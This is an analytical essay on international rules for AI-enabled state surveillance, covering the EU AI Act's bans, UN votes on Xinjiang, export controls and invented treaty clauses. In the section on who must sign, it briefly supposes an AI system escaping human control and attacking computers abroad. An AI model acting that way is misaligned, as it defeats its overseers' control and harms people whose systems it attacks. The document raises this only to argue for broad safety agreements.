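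Migrants also get less protection. The ban on live face recognition covers publicly accessible places, but the Act's introduction excludes border control areas from that category. Authorities must register most high-risk AI systems in a public database, but those for policing, migration and asylum go in a section the public can't see. Eurodac, the Entry/Exit System and other large EU databases on foreigners may have until the end of 2030 to make their AI comply with the Act's general rules, though the bans already apply to them.

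In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the duties for high-risk systems, which include a large share of police and border AI. It did not propose weakening the bans on scraping, social scoring or live face recognition. If regulators had less to enforce outside the bans, the exact scope of each ban would matter even more.

### A ban made for China that fits a welfare office

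European politicians often explained the ban on social scoring by pointing to China. China's social credit system consists largely of blacklists for offences such as ignoring court debts, along with local schemes. Despite its reputation, it does not give every citizen a single score, but fear of such a score helped make the ban one of the least controversial in the Act.

The Act's definition covers AI that evaluates people over time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the result leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. It does not mention China or any type of government. The Commission's first draft applied only to public authorities and those acting for them, but the final ban also covers private companies.

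A European welfare office that uses software to decide which benefit claimants to investigate for fraud can easily come within this definition. Declared income and savings are relevant to that decision. But if the software also raises a claimant's score because her husband is foreign or because of what she posts on social media, it is using information from one part of her life against her in another. The Commission gave almost the same example of a banned system in its guidelines of February 2025. It also said that being picked for extra inspection could count as unfavourable treatment, even if the inspectors found nothing wrong.

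The Dutch tax authority used software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk when it checked childcare benefit claims. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and drove many into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A Dutch court had already stopped another system, SyRI, because it violated the right to private life. SyRI combined data from many government agencies to find likely fraudsters.

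SlimmeCheck, the system Amsterdam abandoned, is a harder case. It wrongly flagged people who were not Dutch more often than others, but bias alone does not make it a social scoring system. A court would have to decide whether the system's data came from an unrelated setting and whether an investigation was a disproportionate response. If it found neither, the city would still have to obey discrimination law.

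This is the best example of a rule that serves both agendas. European governments wrote it with an autocracy in mind, but it describes a practice rather than a country, so it also limits what they can do to their own poorest citizens. It has no force in China, so it doesn't protect anyone from the system that made the rule popular.

### A new forum, and a divided vote

UN members now have a forum for discussing AI, but it was not designed to negotiate a ban on surveillance. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of meetings for governments and others. It planned the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The dialogue covers only non-military AI. Its listed topics include human rights and human oversight of AI but not surveillance, which a delegate could raise under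 either.

States now disagree even about supporting this forum. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft endorsing the dialogue and the scientific panel, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (RAPSI, 2026). The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the EU objected, according to *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026). Fewer than half of the states taking part voted for it, whereas 93 percent had supported the text on human-rights defenders the same month. The two texts covered different subjects, but the votes suggest that states find it easier to condemn unlawful surveillance in general terms than to agree on who should run AI talks.

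### Wide agreement or strict rules

Set side by side, the texts show a trade-off between how much they demand and how many states have accepted them:

| Text | Strongest wording on surveillance | Binding? | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN privacy resolutions | States should review mass surveillance | No | The General Assembly |
| UNESCO recommendation | Nobody should use AI for mass surveillance | No | 193 states, including China |
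| Council of Europe convention | Each state should assess whether to ban uses that violate rights | Yes, on states that ratify it, except for national security | Mostly European states and their allies have signed |
| EU AI Act | Specific bans on scraping, social scoring and live face recognition | Yes, except for national security and listed police uses | 27 EU states |

UNESCO's members could adopt a sweeping ban because they were free to ignore it. When governments expected a court or regulator to enforce the rules, they wrote narrower ones and exempted their intelligence agencies. These exemptions are some evidence that governments took the binding texts seriously, but they also mean that the binding rules don't cover the agencies that could do most to keep a leader in power.

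The European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, is binding and has no general exemption for national security. A government may cite national security to justify interfering with someone's privacy, but judges then decide whether the interference was necessary. In 2021, in a case brought by Big Brother Watch and other groups, the European Court of Human Rights applied the Convention to one of the British programmes that Snowden had exposed. The court accepted that a state could intercept communications in bulk, but ruled that Britain had violated the rights to privacy and free expression, partly because no independent body had authorised the interception.

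States can agree to let an international court judge their surveillance. European governments did so in the European Convention on Human Rights, but that was a general treaty signed in 1950, long before computers could search millions of messages. Getting the same promise today from a government that already had this technology would be much harder. Any government can also leave the Convention, as Russia's departure showed, and people are most likely to need the court when their government no longer wants to obey it.

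None of these binding rules governs what the Chinese police do in China, and few of them restrict American agencies. Democracies as well as autocracies have been an obstacle. The United States and its allies did most to soften the 2013 resolution, while Russia sponsored the next one and China accepted UNESCO's ban. Each government was most cautious about wording that might affect its own current practices.

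States also seem readier to support a text that names no country. On 18 November 2026, the General Assembly's human-rights committee passed a resolution on North Korea that raised new concerns about the country's digital surveillance. The vote was 95 to 14, with 58 abstentions, according to IANS's *UN committee adopts North Korean human rights resolution for 22nd year* (2026). The text on human-rights defenders received 167 votes. The comparison is imperfect, because the resolution on North Korea covers many other abuses. The United States abstained for the first time, over a reference to the International Criminal Court, not over surveillance.

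## What happens when a rule is aimed at one kind of state?

Governments at the United Nations supported a general text on surveillance much more readily than one about North Korea, a poor and isolated country. Singling out China is harder. On 6 October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council, which has 47 elected member states, voted against holding a debate about China's Xinjiang region.

### A debate that never took place

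Five weeks earlier, the office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights had reported on China's treatment of the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The office found credible evidence of torture and sexual violence, and thought the abuses might be crimes against humanity. The United States, Britain and other Western governments drafted a response, the UN Human Rights Council's *Debate on the situation of human rights* (2022), which took note of the report and scheduled a debate for the following spring. They did not ask the Council to condemn China or investigate further.

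The Council rejected even this, by 19 votes to 17 with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts 21 Texts and Rejects One Draft Decision* (2022). As a member, China voted on its own case, but the draft would have failed even without China's vote.

At the same session, the Council passed texts critical of two other countries. One strengthened the UN's work collecting evidence of abuses in Sri Lanka. *Key votes and joint statements*, an analysis by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, records that the other appointed an expert to monitor human rights in Russia.

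| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on Xinjiang | 17 | 19 | 11 | Rejected |
| Expert on Russia | 17 | 6 | 24 | Adopted |
| Evidence on Sri Lanka | 20 | 7 | 20 | Adopted |

The text on Russia demanded much more than the debate proposed in the Xinjiang draft, but got the same number of votes in favour. It passed because most of the other members abstained. None of the 13 African states on the Council supported it, but 12 abstained, according to CIVICUS Lens' *UN Human Rights Council takes action on Russia*. VOA's *UN Council Rejects Uyghur Resolution on China by Narrow Margin* (2022) reported that eight of the 13 voted against the Xinjiang draft. At least seven African governments therefore abstained on Russia but voted against debating Xinjiang.

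China's economic weight probably explains some of this. In The Geneva Observer's *Refusal to discuss the human rights situation in China*, a Western ambassador pointed out that China was the largest trading partner of more than a hundred countries. Russia was also harder to defend because it had invaded Ukraine that February. A voting country's type of government explains less than one might expect. Indonesia, Namibia, Nepal and Senegal all hold competitive elections but voted with China, and Argentina, Brazil, India and Mexico abstained.

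### The complaint about selectivity

China's ambassador, Chen Xu, called the draft an example of politicisation and warned that "tomorrow, any other developing country is going to be targeted". That gave governments that did not want scrutiny of their own prisons or police a reason to oppose the draft. Olaf Wientzek of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung told The Geneva Observer that some members did not want debates about any particular state because they feared being next.

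The sponsors tried to reassure them by placing the debate under a less serious agenda item than they could have chosen and offering to wait two years before proposing anything else about China. These concessions were not enough. *Two votes, two standards* (Liang, 2022), a column in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, describes the modest request as a trick to lower other members' resistance to Western interference.

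The sponsors also said they accepted the same scrutiny. The American ambassador, Michèle Taylor, told the Council that no country had a perfect record and that none, including her own, should be exempt from discussion. Britain's ambassador made the same point about his country in a speech after the vote (Manley 2022, *UN Human Rights Council 51*).

Chen was right that governments choose their targets politically. The United States, for example, was not proposing a debate about American prisons. But selectivity is a reason to hold more debates, and it does not affect whether the report was accurate. Its investigators had relied extensively on China's own records.

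The vote is imperfect evidence about AI. The report covered detention, torture and forced labour as well as surveillance, and nobody put a general text on the same abuses to the Council that day for comparison. The vote still shows how little the members would agree to once a text named China.

### Criticism from friends and from rivals

Governments also criticise one another in the Universal Periodic Review, which every UN member goes through every few years. The government under review presents a report on human rights at home, and other governments then share 140 minutes to comment and make recommendations. The government under review has to say publicly which recommendations it accepts.

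In *The relational politics of shame*, Terman and Voeten (2017) used 41,066 of these recommendations to find out whether it matters who is criticising. They graded each one by how much it demanded. Governments accepted 96 percent of those that offered praise or asked for minimal change, such as sharing best practices, and 84 percent of those that asked for a general effort, but only 56 percent of those that asked for specific changes in behaviour.

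Terman and Voeten then measured how close each pair of governments was, using military alliances, arms sales, aid and similarity in UN General Assembly votes. They accounted for the subject and severity of each recommendation, and for differences in how harshly governments criticize and how readily they agree.

States were gentler when they reviewed their friends. Tunisia was a dictatorship when it was reviewed in 2008, less than three years before Tunisians overthrew their president. More than 50 of the 64 states that spoke congratulated it. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy.

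But governments were more likely to listen when friends did criticise them. A government was 6 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation from a state whose UN voting was one standard deviation closer to its own. For the most demanding recommendations, the difference was 8 points, so a government that would normally accept 56 out of 100 might accept about 64 from the closer state. Governments were also 5 or 6 points more likely to accept recommendations from countries that sold them weapons. The results for aid were inconsistent, and alliances made no clear difference once UN voting was taken into account.

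Terman and Voeten think a government finds a friend's criticism more believable than an enemy's. It can dismiss an enemy's criticism as an attempt to embarrass it, but a friend has no such motive and risks a useful relationship by speaking.

Another possible explanation is that friends know what a government is already willing to do and word their requests accordingly. A three-level scale of severity would miss much of that tact. Accepting a recommendation is also only a promise. The organisation UPR Info found in an earlier count that, within two and a half years, governments had at least partly carried out 48 percent of the recommendations they accepted and 19 percent of those they did not. They would probably have carried out some of the accepted ones anyway. Terman and Voeten say their results cannot establish whether the reviews improve human rights.

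### Does shaming backfire?

Rochelle Terman's later book, *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, goes further. She argues that criticising a rival often provokes defiance and can make abuses worse, according to UChicago News' *When does shaming work*. Governments criticise their rivals freely and their friends reluctantly, so shaming is most common where it is least likely to work. In a summary for Public Seminar, Terman says the book draws on data from many countries, survey experiments and a detailed case study.

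Research on China supports part of this. Gruffydd-Jones, a political scientist at the University of Kent, analysed how Chinese state media reported foreign pressure over human rights, and tested how Chinese citizens reacted to pressure over women's rights. Such pressure could make people think about defending their country rather than about the individuals whose rights were at stake, and could leave them more satisfied with their government. An autocracy may therefore choose to publicise some foreign criticism.

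But foreign criticism can also work as intended. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz used survey experiments in the United States to show that criticism from other countries made Americans more supportive of complying with the Paris Agreement on climate change. The result may not apply to surveillance in China, because climate policy is a different subject and Americans can vote out a government that ignores them. It does suggest that criticism is more promising where a state has agreed to a rule and its citizens can act if the government breaks it.

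None of this research is about AI surveillance. Terman and Voeten sorted recommendations into eight subjects, including physical safety, justice and migration, and had no separate category for surveillance or privacy. The pattern probably applies to surveillance too, because a government has the same reason to distrust a rival's criticism on any subject. The size of the effect could be quite different, because most governments defend their cameras, while none openly defends torture, and states have not agreed on what mass surveillance is. AI is also a source of military and commercial power, so when American officials criticise Chinese surveillance while restricting chip sales to China, Beijing has an extra reason to treat the criticism as part of the competition between the two countries.

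If governments do listen more to their friends than to their rivals, the most persuasive critics of China would be governments like Pakistan's and Kazakhstan's, which both voted against the debate on Xinjiang. Britain would be more likely to listen to Germany or Canada than to Russia about its police surveillance vans. But friendly governments often share intelligence as well as values, so they have a reason to keep quiet about each other's surveillance.

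### What China means by "ideological lines"

China's leader, Xi Jinping, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its limits on chip exports. In the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to stop other countries from developing AI. It says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, regardless of their "size, strength, or social system". Amodei's case for denying chips to China is close to what the government opposes here.

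The Chinese government has kept to this position. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that authoritarian regimes were using AI to control their citizens and subsidising cheap technology for export. In reply, a Chinese spokesman again rejected ideological lines, the Global Times reported in *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025). That July, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) called for "global solidarity" on AI. According to the ministry, a statement in September put sovereign equality first among five principles and called for developing countries to have a greater say.

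This objection mixes two ideas. One is that the same rules should apply to every country, which rights campaigners also believe. The other is that each government should decide how to treat its own population, which they reject. The law firm Akin Gump's *Global AI Governance Initiative* summarises a clause that would base rules on "full respect for policies and practices among countries". A Chinese official could cite that clause to defend the police platform in Xinjiang. But a treaty that forbade every government to scan crowds would not distinguish between countries by ideology, so Beijing would need some other reason to refuse it.

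Chinese officials also answer criticism by pointing to American spying. They often call the United States an "empire of hacking" and cite PRISM, one of the programmes that Edward Snowden exposed. In its 2020 Global Data Security Initiative, China asked governments to oppose "mass surveillance against other States". That rule would protect a German chancellor's phone from the Americans but not a teacher in Xinjiang from the local police. Anthropic's limit on the Pentagon had the opposite gap, because it protected only Americans.

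American officials complain that China is already influencing the rules through technical standards. In 2019, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing face recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Developing countries often adopt the agency's standards as policy, which makes it easier for companies whose designs match the standards to sell there. The officials worry that such standards could spread Chinese practices along with Chinese products.

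That is a reasonable concern, but a technical standard does not require anyone to watch a crowd. A specification for storing face images would be equally useful to police in Nairobi and Nottingham. The United States also has influence, because its National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the best-known tests of face recognition accuracy, and Chinese companies have entered them.

### Measures that need no consent

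A government can restrict what its own companies sell to China without China's agreement. In October 2019, the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply them. Twenty were police and other government bodies in Xinjiang, and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face recognition developers SenseTime and Megvii. The department listed them for their conduct, citing their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities, but it applied no comparable penalty to American suppliers of police technology.

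In December 2021, the US Treasury also barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, just as the company was about to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and raised about $740 million before the end of the month.

The restrictions on supplies had gaps as well. SenseTime told investors that the Entity List covered only one of its subsidiaries. In 2023, the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a speech recognition company on the list, had rented access to Nvidia chips that it was not allowed to buy. Renting computing power was not clearly illegal, because export rules mainly covered shipments of goods.

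Hikvision's sales rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 89 billion in 2023. They might have risen faster without the restrictions, but the growth makes it unlikely that the listing crippled the company. There is some evidence that listing affected its behaviour. Washington listed five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang in 2023, and the company later reported that it had ended their contracts there. However, another company could have taken over the cameras, leaving residents under the same surveillance.

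Whether these measures succeeded depends on their purpose. Even restrictions with gaps achieve something if the aim was to keep American companies from helping with repression, but there is little sign that they have made the Chinese government dismantle its surveillance. A third possible aim is to slow China's progress towards much more powerful AI, which is Amodei's main concern. Sales of street cameras are a poor measure of that progress.

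Some restrictions protect the buyer's secrets without limiting surveillance of the public. In November 2022, British ministers told government departments to stop equipping sensitive sites with cameras from companies subject to China's security laws, because they were worried about spying by Beijing. The order did not limit how British police could use cameras from other manufacturers.

Governments have also tried a more general rule for exports. In March 2023, the United States and 24 other countries endorsed a voluntary code of conduct on export controls and human rights. They promised to consider human rights when deciding whether to license technology that a buyer could misuse for serious abuses. The code names no target country, so an official who followed it would ask how the buying country's police were likely to use the software, even if that country held elections. But each government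 makes that judgment for itself, and China, a major exporter of surveillance equipment, did not join.

### Who supplied China's police?

Foreign companies helped Chinese ones build China's surveillance system. In 2020, Amnesty International found that three European companies had sold surveillance technology to China. The French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, won a contract in 2015 to supply face recognition to the Shanghai police. The Swedish company Axis supplied cameras for police surveillance projects. The Dutch company Noldus sold software for reading emotions in people's faces to Chinese public security bodies and universities.

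The Associated Press reported in September 2025, after studying leaked and public documents, that American technology companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state over more than two decades. It described IBM's work with a Chinese defence contractor on a national policing system in 2009. The companies replied that they had obeyed the law and export controls at the time. In 2020, the New York Times reported that a computing centre in Xinjiang's capital, which police used to analyse surveillance footage, ran on Intel and Nvidia chips. Both companies said they had not known of any misuse.

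Companies in democracies profited from supplying surveillance technology, and their governments mostly allowed the sales, so it is hard to describe surveillance as something autocracies do and democracies oppose. The Chinese government is still more responsible than the American one, because Chinese officials decided whom to detain and American salespeople could not have stopped them.

This history gives mixed support to export controls as a way to prevent a permanent Chinese autocracy. They might have made a real difference in 2009, when the Chinese police needed foreign help. They are likely to matter less for cameras and face recognition now that Chinese companies make their own, although the most advanced chips are harder to replace. Rights campaigners can draw a more direct lesson, which is that a British or American law against supplying mass surveillance abroad would bind companies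 within reach of that country's courts, without needing China's agreement.

### Democracies write principles for themselves

In March 2023, a group of democracies set out how they themselves should use surveillance. All 36 members at the time of the Freedom Online Coalition, an association of governments that supports human rights on the internet, agreed to its *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023). The United States was one of them. Eight other countries, including Albania, Ecuador and Iceland, helped develop the text, according to ICNL's *Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023). The members and these eight countries make up the 44 endorsements counted in Nextgov's *Guiding Principles on Spyware Emphasize Human Rights, Accountability* (2023).

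The principles are voluntary and cover three kinds of misuse:

- controlling the internet to suppress human rights and unjustly limit access to information
- combining advanced video surveillance with AI to "persistently identify and monitor people without an appropriate legal basis"
- analysing large amounts of data to enforce laws in a discriminatory way, or to target journalists, dissidents and vulnerable groups for social and political control

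Several of the recommendations would have helped people in earlier cases. The signatories say governments should give anyone who claims to be a victim of misuse access to an effective remedy, test their systems for bias and limit how long they keep data. They also encourage officials to log how they use surveillance, which Moscow's police did not have to do when they tracked down Nikolay Glukhin.

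The principles are weakly worded where it matters most to campaigners. Under them, continuous AI monitoring is a problem only if it lacks "an appropriate legal basis", and each country writes its own laws. The High Court has ruled that the Metropolitan Police's policy on live face recognition is lawful, so the force could argue that its vans fall outside the principles. Legal protections "may incorporate" necessity and proportionality, both of which the European Convention on Human Rights requires. Governments may use face recognition when it is "lawful and appropriate in the circumstances". UNESCO's Recommendation, which China accepted, rejects mass surveillance more plainly.

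At first the United States promoted the principles energetically. In a statement republished by HSToday, the State Department said it was "proud to join" the other countries endorsing them. That autumn, Michèle Taylor spoke for 59 countries at the Human Rights Council about the need for safeguards on surveillance, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement Presented at the 54th Session* (2023). The joint statement named no country, and more than three times as many governments joined it as had voted for the debate on Xinjiang. The comparison is loose because any UN member could join the statement, while only the Council's 47 members could vote.

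The United States has since left the coalition. On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the coalition (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). In the order, he called membership contrary to American interests but gave no reason specific to the coalition, and Just Security called explanations for its inclusion somewhat speculative. The American government gave formal notice on 10 February, according to the Freedom Online Coalition (2026). The coalition said it regretted the decision and would welcome the country back.

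The order does not mention the surveillance principles, which were never binding and so placed no legal duty on the United States. But the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, no longer takes part in the group that wrote them. Chinese diplomats can now point out that Washington has abandoned rules it used to recommend to others.

The remaining governments have carried on. The Freedom Online Coalition's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 41 members as of April, including Britain, Germany, Japan, Kenya and Mexico. Iceland and Colombia have joined since 2023, and Colombia has also endorsed the surveillance principles, according to the coalition. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI in July, members called for AI governance based on human-rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

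Membership does not guarantee good conduct at home. Tunisia is still a member, although its president suspended the elected parliament in 2021 and has since ruled with few checks on his power. Britain is also a member, and the principles do not prevent it from expanding its fleet of face recognition vans.

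## Are the two agendas incompatible in negotiation?

The Freedom Online Coalition's principles bind nobody, and China had no part in writing them. Someone who wanted one treaty to cover police cameras in both Xinjiang and Nottingham might look at this record and decide that it can't be done. Their argument would have four premises:

1. A useful rule needs China's consent.
2. China will not accept a rule aimed at its form of government.
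3. Democracies that use these tools will not accept a rule that binds their own police.
4. No wording avoids both problems.

If all four are true, governments cannot make a useful agreement on AI surveillance, but that would not show that the two agendas conflict. British police would resist a ban on their cameras even if nobody had ever worried about a permanent dictatorship in China. The agendas conflict only if pressing for one makes the other harder to achieve, for instance if a clause about Xinjiang drove away a government that would have accepted limits on face recognition.

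### Who has to sign?

The first premise better fits the danger of losing control of AI. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against this danger, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. That is plausible, because an AI system that escaped human control in Shenzhen could attack computers in Bristol, so an agreement that left out one of the leading developers would leave everybody exposed.

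Police surveillance mostly affects people where the police work. If Britain took down its cameras, shoppers in Nottingham would benefit at once, whatever the police did in Beijing. Britain would also not fall behind other countries, as it might if it slowed its AI development alone. Rights campaigners can therefore pursue most of what they want without an international agreement.

People whose main fear is a permanent Chinese autocracy have more reason to accept it. A treaty without China could still limit what its members sell to Chinese police. It could also reduce the second danger on Amodei's list, that a democracy with advanced AI turns it on its own people. But the Chinese government could keep using what it already has.

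### What would China refuse?

The failed debate on Xinjiang and China's objection to "ideological lines" support the second premise, but that premise rules out very little, because a treaty on surveillance need not mention forms of government. China accepted UNESCO's sentence against mass surveillance, and it joined the UN treaties against racial discrimination and torture in the 1980s. Several prominent Chinese scientists and institutions have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their signatures don't commit the Chinese government, and the organisers did not ask signatories to endorse any particular red line.

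China might also refuse a neutral rule if outsiders could enforce it. When it joined the torture convention, it opted out of the procedure that lets UN experts investigate signs of systematic torture. It would be more accurate to assume that China will not let foreigners check how it watches its own population. The United States would probably not want foreigners inspecting the FBI either.

Governments do not always avoid treaties with inspections. Among more than 200 global environmental treaties, those with more specific obligations attracted fewer members, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no such effect. However, environmental inspectors do not learn which dissidents the police are following, so this finding may not apply to treaties on AI surveillance.

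### Would democracies bind their own police?

European governments have already banned some AI surveillance practices, so the third premise is false as it stands. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the rules of places that have no leading AI developer of their own, including the European Union. They describe the eight bans in the EU's AI Act, on practices such as scraping faces and live face recognition, as the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in their sample.

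A defender of the premise could answer that EU governments kept exceptions for serious crimes and excluded national security altogether. Britain is also buying more face recognition vans, and American immigration agents are scanning faces in the street. This evidence supports a weaker premise, that many democracies will accept limits on their police but not a total ban, and will try to keep their intelligence agencies out of any agreement. That would disappoint Amnesty International, but negotiators could still pursue limits on police use.

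### Four draft clauses

The fourth premise is about wording, so the best way to test it is to try some. Here are four invented clauses:

- *Autocracies only:* no autocratic government may use AI for mass surveillance.
- *Universal ban:* no government may use AI for mass biometric surveillance, such as scanning the faces of a crowd.
- *Ban with an exemption:* the universal ban applies except where a government is protecting national security.
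- *Ban on targeting beliefs and identity:* no government may use AI to identify people for their political opinions, religion or ethnicity.

The judgments in this table are the author's analysis:

| Clause | Likely objectors | Lock-in harm covered | Rights harm covered | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies only | China, Russia, many developing countries, rights groups | The most feared places, but only if they sign; no backsliding democracies | None in democracies | Cameras and software, once everyone agrees which states are autocracies |
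| Universal ban | China, Russia, Britain, the United States | Tracking by face, but not AI that reads messages | Most police face recognition, but not plate readers | Cameras, contracts and installed software |
| Ban with an exemption | Rights groups, few governments | Very little, since rulers can call opponents a security threat | Ordinary police work, but not intelligence agencies | Only systems the government does not label as security |
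| Ban on targeting beliefs and identity | Security agencies in many countries; China, if the rule had real checks | The search for opponents, by camera or by message | Political and ethnic profiling, but not scanning crowds for robbers | Software categories, watchlists and search logs |

The autocracies-only clause is the worst of the four for both agendas. Somebody would have to decide each year which countries it covered, and a leader who was dismantling a democracy could build a surveillance system before the country's rating changed. The clause would have covered Viktor Orbán's Hungary for years, but only if Orbán had agreed to join. Rights groups would reject the double standard, and the governments the clause was meant to restrain would refuse to join.

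The universal ban is closest to what rights campaigners ask for. It would also cover some of the concerns about China without naming China. But governments openly defend the practice it forbids. British ministers say facial recognition vans catch rapists, and Chinese officials make a similar claim about terrorists. To sign, each government would have to admit that it had to stop the practice.

The ban on targeting beliefs and identity would be harder to oppose in public, since no government openly says it wants to find people because of their religion. It also has a precedent in binding law, an EU ban on using biometric data to infer people's political opinions (listed by Schwab and colleagues). The invented clause goes further because it would also cover messages, donations and shopping records. Democracies would have something to change too, because *From Democracies to Autocracies* reports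 that systems under both kinds of regime encode traits that identify members of vulnerable groups.

This clause would need careful drafting, because researchers testing whether a camera misidentifies Black people more often than others have to know which of their volunteers are Black. Police investigating a neo-Nazi bomb plot will also inevitably learn about the suspects' politics. It should therefore forbid officials to single people out *because of* their opinions, religion or ethnicity, but leave them free to investigate a suspect who happens to have strong opinions.

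A government could still get around it with an ordinary criminal law. Moscow's police could say they looked for Nikolay Glukhin because he had broken the rules on demonstrations, not because he supported a jailed activist. An inspector would need to check whether the police had also used the software on people who broke similar rules for other reasons, such as football fans who blocked a street. If they used it only on the government's critics, their explanation would be hard to believe.

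So the fourth premise is probably false too. The ban on targeting people for their beliefs or identity does not single out China, and it lets London's police keep searching for robbers. It covers the use of surveillance that matters most to people worried about lock-in, which is finding opponents before they can organise. Rights campaigners would gain less, because police could still scan crowds.

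Governments might also find it easy to sign because they could deny that the clause applies to what they do. China says its policies in Xinjiang are about terrorism, not religion, so it could join and change nothing. The clause would be worth much more if someone could check such claims.

### What an inspector could find

Existing bans are often weak on detecting breaches. Schwab and colleagues recorded 127 prohibitions, and 56 percent of them do not specify who would notice a breach. The 39 absolute bans were worse, since 27 included no way to detect one. Among the prohibitions that did address detection, over half relied on the regulated organisation to monitor itself. These figures cover only the texts of the bans, so some breaches might still come to light through ordinary police work or complaints.

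Bans on uses of AI are harder to check in advance than bans on what a system can do. A government can test a model before release to see whether it will help somebody make a nerve agent, but testing a camera won't show whose faces the police will later put on the watchlist.

Proposals for checking compliance with other AI treaties also offer limited help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) deals with large-scale computing that uses thousands of AI chips for months. Inspectors might find a datacentre of that size from its power supply or its purchases, but police can run face recognition with far less computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends making violations many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. That approach may not suit surveillance rules, which an officer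 might be able to break just by adding a name to a list.

A treaty could instead require police to log every search and let an independent body read the logs. Journalists in Cleveland used such logs to find immigration-related searches of the city's plate-reader data. This would work best in countries where the body really was independent. Outsiders have learned a lot about China's surveillance from government contracts and leaked police files, but the government could stop publishing its contracts if it expected foreigners to read them.

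These checks would also need limits. Search logs contain the names of people the police are interested in, including victims and witnesses. An international body that copied all the logs would hold a very dangerous file. For the reasons Bryan Caplan gives, it would be safer to leave the logs in each country and let inspectors examine samples.

### How an agreement gets diluted

Negotiators who want as many signatures as possible will be tempted by the ban with a national security exemption. Britain could accept it with a few added exceptions for serious crime, and China could accept it by classifying the Xinjiang police platform as a security system. The resulting treaty would leave cameras running in both London and Xinjiang. The risk of dilution is that the text most states accept restrains neither agenda's main concern.

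The exemption would also give governments a reason to move surveillance to the agencies that are hardest to supervise. *From Democracies to Autocracies* found that centralised systems run by security and military bodies often escape formal oversight. The scope of such an exemption also depends on who defines it. South Korea's AI law does not cover AI that the state uses solely for national defence or security, and a presidential decree sets out what that includes.

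Both groups of campaigners use language that could encourage a weaker agreement, though they mean different things by it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", which lets the government willing to accept the least set the standard. Global Partners Digital wants enforceable red lines to be "the minimum common denominator for accountability", based on human-rights law that states have already accepted, so a government that falls short is breaking that law.

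Political scientists have studied the general problem as a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which a treaty with more members can demand less of each. In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) describes a model of how this could happen. Suppose that eleven governments want to let their police keep face data for different periods. The strictest wants 10 days, the next 20, and so on up to 110. If they all vote on one limit, the majority will settle on 60 days, the middle government's choice. If only the five strictest take part, they will settle on 30.

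The broad treaty's weaker limit might still do more good. Suppose each treaty sets a maximum, and governments that prefer a shorter period keep their own. The average across the eleven countries would fall from 60 days to about 46 under the broad treaty, but only to about 57 under the strict one. However, this assumes that the five governments wanting more than 60 days sign the broad treaty despite voting against it, and Gilligan points out that states can refuse. If those five stayed out, every remaining member would already be within the limit and the treaty would change nothing.

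Gilligan also shows that the trade-off depends on requiring every member to adopt the same policy. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, allowed countries different levels of pollution. If a treaty can require more of some members than of others, adding a reluctant country need not weaken the commitments of the rest.

Rights campaigners could hardly accept a treaty that gave people in China weaker rights than people in France. They might accept the same final standard with different deadlines, such as two years for a country with a few surveillance vans and six for one with millions of cameras. But Gilligan's model applies to problems like pollution, where each country gains when the others cut back. The British government gains very little when Chinese police delete a photograph of somebody in Chengdu, so it has less reason to offer anything in return.

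A weak treaty can be worse than none if governments use it to excuse surveillance. A minister asked about cameras at a protest could reply that the cameras comply with the international agreement. Drafters can reduce this danger by stating that nothing in the treaty permits surveillance forbidden by other human-rights law. If they cannot remove a national security exemption, they could at least require a court to approve each use of it.

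### One agreement or several?

Governments do not have to put everything in one text. A group of willing states could agree on the universal ban and let other states join later. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests that such a group could start negotiating a binding treaty, with a clear list of prohibitions, checks that an auditor could carry out, and an independent body to oversee them.

According to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), the powerful states that lead in AI may also be the most opposed to global rules, and they have resisted agreements on landmines and cyberwarfare. Waiting for them could take a very long time. The paper notes that some people have therefore recommended starting with a critical mass of countries when dealing with military AI.

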